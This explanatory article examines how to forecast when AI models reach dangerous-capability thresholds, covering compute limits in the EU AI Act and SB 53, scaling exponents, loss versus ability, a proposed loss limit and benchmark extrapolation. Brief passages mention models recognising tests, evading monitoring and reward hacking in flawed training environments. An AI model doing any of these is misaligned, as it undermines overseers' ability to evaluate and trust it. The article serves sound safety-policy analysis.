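A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer has said in advance would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with a basic technical background create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has similar wording for biological and chemical weapons, and further thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI that speeds up AI research.

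Developers test for such abilities directly. In one type of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate. The results can be inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold, though tests had not shown that it had.

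Laws set thresholds in training compute because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

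More efficient training weakens these limits. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many took far fewer. McCandlish was describing single training runs, so some of these models may exceed California's limit once later training is counted. But if the 44-fold efficiency gain that Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025 held at the frontier, 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 2025 would achieve as much as 10^26 would have in 2019.

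### From dimension to loss

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource, so a small error in α can cause a large error in this multiple. If α is 0.10 ± 0.02, the multiple is between about 320 and 5,800. The same error matters much less when α is larger, because it changes 1/α by about the error divided by α². If α is 0.35 ± 0.02, the multiple is between about 6.5 and 8.2.

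If α = 4/d, the resource needed is 2^(d/4). The table uses three of the published estimates of d for GPT-2-style models and adds d = 20 for comparison. The last column assumes the resource grows tenfold every year.

| Dimension d | α = 4/d | Resource needed to halve the reducible loss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 0.36 | 7 times | 0.8 years |
| 20 | 0.20 | 32 times | 1.5 years |
| 45 | 0.09 | 2,400 times | 3.4 years |
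| 90 | 0.044 | 6 million times | 6.8 years |

A small error in d changes the forecast much more when d is large. If the parameter exponent is 4/d, halving the size term of the loss takes 23 to 45 times as many parameters when d is within 10% of 20, and 1.2 million to 28 million times as many when d is within 10% of 90. If the data exponent is also 4/d, halving both the size and data terms squares the factor, so compute must grow about 1,000 times at d = 20 and 35 trillion times at d = 90.

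The spread in dates is smaller than the spread in resources because, when a resource grows exponentially, the time to reach a given multiple is proportional to the logarithm of that multiple. That logarithm is proportional to d, so the waiting time is too. An eightfold difference in estimates of d therefore gives an eightfold difference in waiting time, from ten months to almost seven years.

The theory gives the latest date by which the loss should reach a given level, because 4/d is a minimum exponent and so sets a maximum on the resources needed. A developer preparing safeguards needs the earliest plausible date. In the collision experiments of Bahl and colleagues, using the minimum exponent overestimated the data needed by a factor of about 33. If the error were similar for language models, a capability would arrive much earlier than forecast. Better algorithms would make it arrive earlier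 still, because they lower the coefficient, which d does not determine. Underestimating d has the opposite effect, because it makes 4/d too large and the forecast too early.

### From loss to ability

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described accurate forecasts of the model's loss and of its success rate on a set of programming problems. The success-rate forecast was based on models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. But the report acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

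A model's ability can rise abruptly even if its loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake at each step is proportional to the reducible loss.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |

The reducible loss halves from each row to the next. The first halving would be hard to detect in a test with a few dozen attempts, while the next two raise the success rate from below 2% to more than a third. A forecaster who knew the loss exactly would still need to know how it relates to mistakes on the task. Real tasks also allow some mistakes to be corrected, and a model may improve at some steps long before others.

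Pretraining loss is a less reliable guide to ability for models trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

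The gap does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index are internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation that created the index. But on the public index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o a score of 128, GPT-4.5 137 and o3 147, although GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is clearly lower than o3's. Similarly, for Anthropic's own models, the score rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet while the loss hardly moved, according to the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

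In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how quickly this happens in models with public weights. Ivanov collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and predicted the public index score from that loss and the finished model's release date. Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores.

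At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half their progress would have occurred without any fall in the loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or a mixture of other texts.

Loss is therefore a useful indicator of ability, but the relation between them changes over time, so a loss level that is safe this year may correspond to a dangerous ability two years later. The change is not always steady. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart and differ by 18 points on the public index, almost three times Ivanov's annual rate. All of Ivanov's models already used reasoning, so that rate leaves out the jump that came when reasoning was introduced.

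Reinforcement learning may not keep adding ability at this pace. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare training a reasoning model with more reinforcement learning to letting it generate more reasoning before it answers. It typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation at answering time. Ord argues that developers could increase this training so much only because they started from a very low base, and that further gains will depend mostly on longer reasoning.

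Forecasting when a model will cross a threshold is also harder if its ability depends on how much computation a user spends on each answer. The same model could be below the threshold with little computation and above it with more, even though the base model's loss and any dimension measured from its data would be identical in both cases.

### A proposal to limit the loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity (the loss) and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He gave the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI system's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

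The post links specific losses to abilities. According to overfeed.news, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but he writes that he does not know what they will be and that current tests may not cover them. He also expects models in this range to be better at recognising when they are being tested.

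The range comes from extrapolating recent progress. No theory explains why 0.70 should matter more than 0.73, and Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is already close to the range. If the loss keeps falling at the 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the waits would be about 17 and 28 months. Calculating the effective compute needed to go from 0.732 to 0.70 gives an even wider range, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss on its code:

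| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase if α_C = 0.18 | Increase if α_C = 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.50 | 2.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.65 | 16 times | 2,000 times |

An accurate value of d would at best narrow the choice between the two columns. It would not say which row to use.

In December, Kaplan welcomed shared measures but argued that a limit on pretraining loss has serious drawbacks. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer could avoid the limit at almost no cost by changing its training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model.

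Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks in artificial environments, and a flawed environment can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting period to find better training methods, which would let them advance quickly once the limit rose.

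Kaplan would instead track the loss alongside the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last three are closer to the risks that developers' frameworks describe, but they require many more tests than the loss, which is quick to measure on a fixed text. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Loss per token is hard to compare across developers because splitting the same text into more tokens lowers it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look further ahead.

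Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens is a straightforward fix for this problem. OpenAI employees told Davidmanheim that such an adjustment would not be difficult, and Ivanov made a similar one. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the loss also depends on the choice of text, and agreeing on a test text is harder. Private text such as OpenAI's own code cannot serve as a common test unless OpenAI shares it.

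Deliberate manipulation has no such remedy. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text that contains the letter, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer would need a subtler method, but Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expects that it would be easy to raise the loss with only trivial harm to useful abilities. Stein-Perlman would prefer limits on compute or delays before deployment. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate.

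The argument for limiting loss is strongest when the alternative is limiting compute. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without using more compute, so only a loss limit would account for it. The Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations show why this matters. But a loss limit covers only one stage of training, and it would at most halve the pace of progress if Ivanov's estimates apply to the leading companies. Ivanov doubts that they would apply exactly, because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

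### Forecasting from measured ability

A forecaster can avoid most of these steps by extrapolating ability directly. The methods need different data and forecast different things.

| Method | What it needs | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | An estimate of d | A minimum exponent |
| Fitted loss curve | Losses from smaller training runs | The loss of a larger model trained in the same way |
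| Capability index | Benchmark scores and release dates | A general score |
| Time horizon | Task results and human completion times | The length of task a model can complete |
| Agent benchmarks | Compute, release dates or general scores | Success rates on particular tasks |

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well such extrapolations work. It fitted eight types of curve to each of four measures of ability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked its predictions against later ones, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main test was accuracy over the following six months.

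Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning best predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and curves that agree over six months can differ greatly over three years.

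The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions, although it had little data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens has no such automatic check, so its trend may differ.

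An index can give a narrow range of dates while its trend holds. At Ivanov's rate for open-weight models, a rise of 15 points takes 12 to 16 months. But the trend has changed before. The best score on the public index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this acceleration came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. If so, a trend fitted to the best model from any company combines companies that sped up at different times, and the next change may depend on when a particular company adopts a new method.

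There is also no agreed score at which a model becomes dangerous, so a developer who could predict exactly when a model would score 170 might still not know whether that model would help a novice build a weapon.

Time horizons have more concrete units. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and defines a model's horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which come from a limited number of successful attempts. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

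The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift them by a factor of 2.3. Even that is small compared with the uncertainty in the dimension estimates. If horizons double every six months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by about seven months. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

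*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts agents' abilities more directly. It compares six methods by testing them on past results. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and then convert it into a score. The Apollo Research summary describes using such ratings to forecast performance on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research tasks.

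Those forecasts come in two versions because results also depend on elicitation, which means giving a model suitable tools, instructions and time. The lower forecast assumes a basic set-up with no extra computation for answering, and the higher one assumes a better-optimised agent. A safety threshold should normally be based on the higher forecast, since a determined user will try to get the most out of a model.

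All of these methods depend on tests that keep up with the models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe how this is getting harder for abilities that could speed up AI research. An extrapolation depends most on the newest models' scores, so when those scores are less certain, the next forecast is too.

None of these ability forecasts uses d. Tests of the dimension theory predict exponents or losses, not abilities. The pilot-run forecast that Miñoza and colleagues propose becomes an ordinary loss extrapolation if the researcher calculates d from α. Dimension could be more useful for a new kind of data, such as recordings from an unfamiliar scientific instrument, if a researcher could estimate d before training a family of models. Language model developers already have years of training runs and test results,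 which are more direct evidence about the next model than d is.
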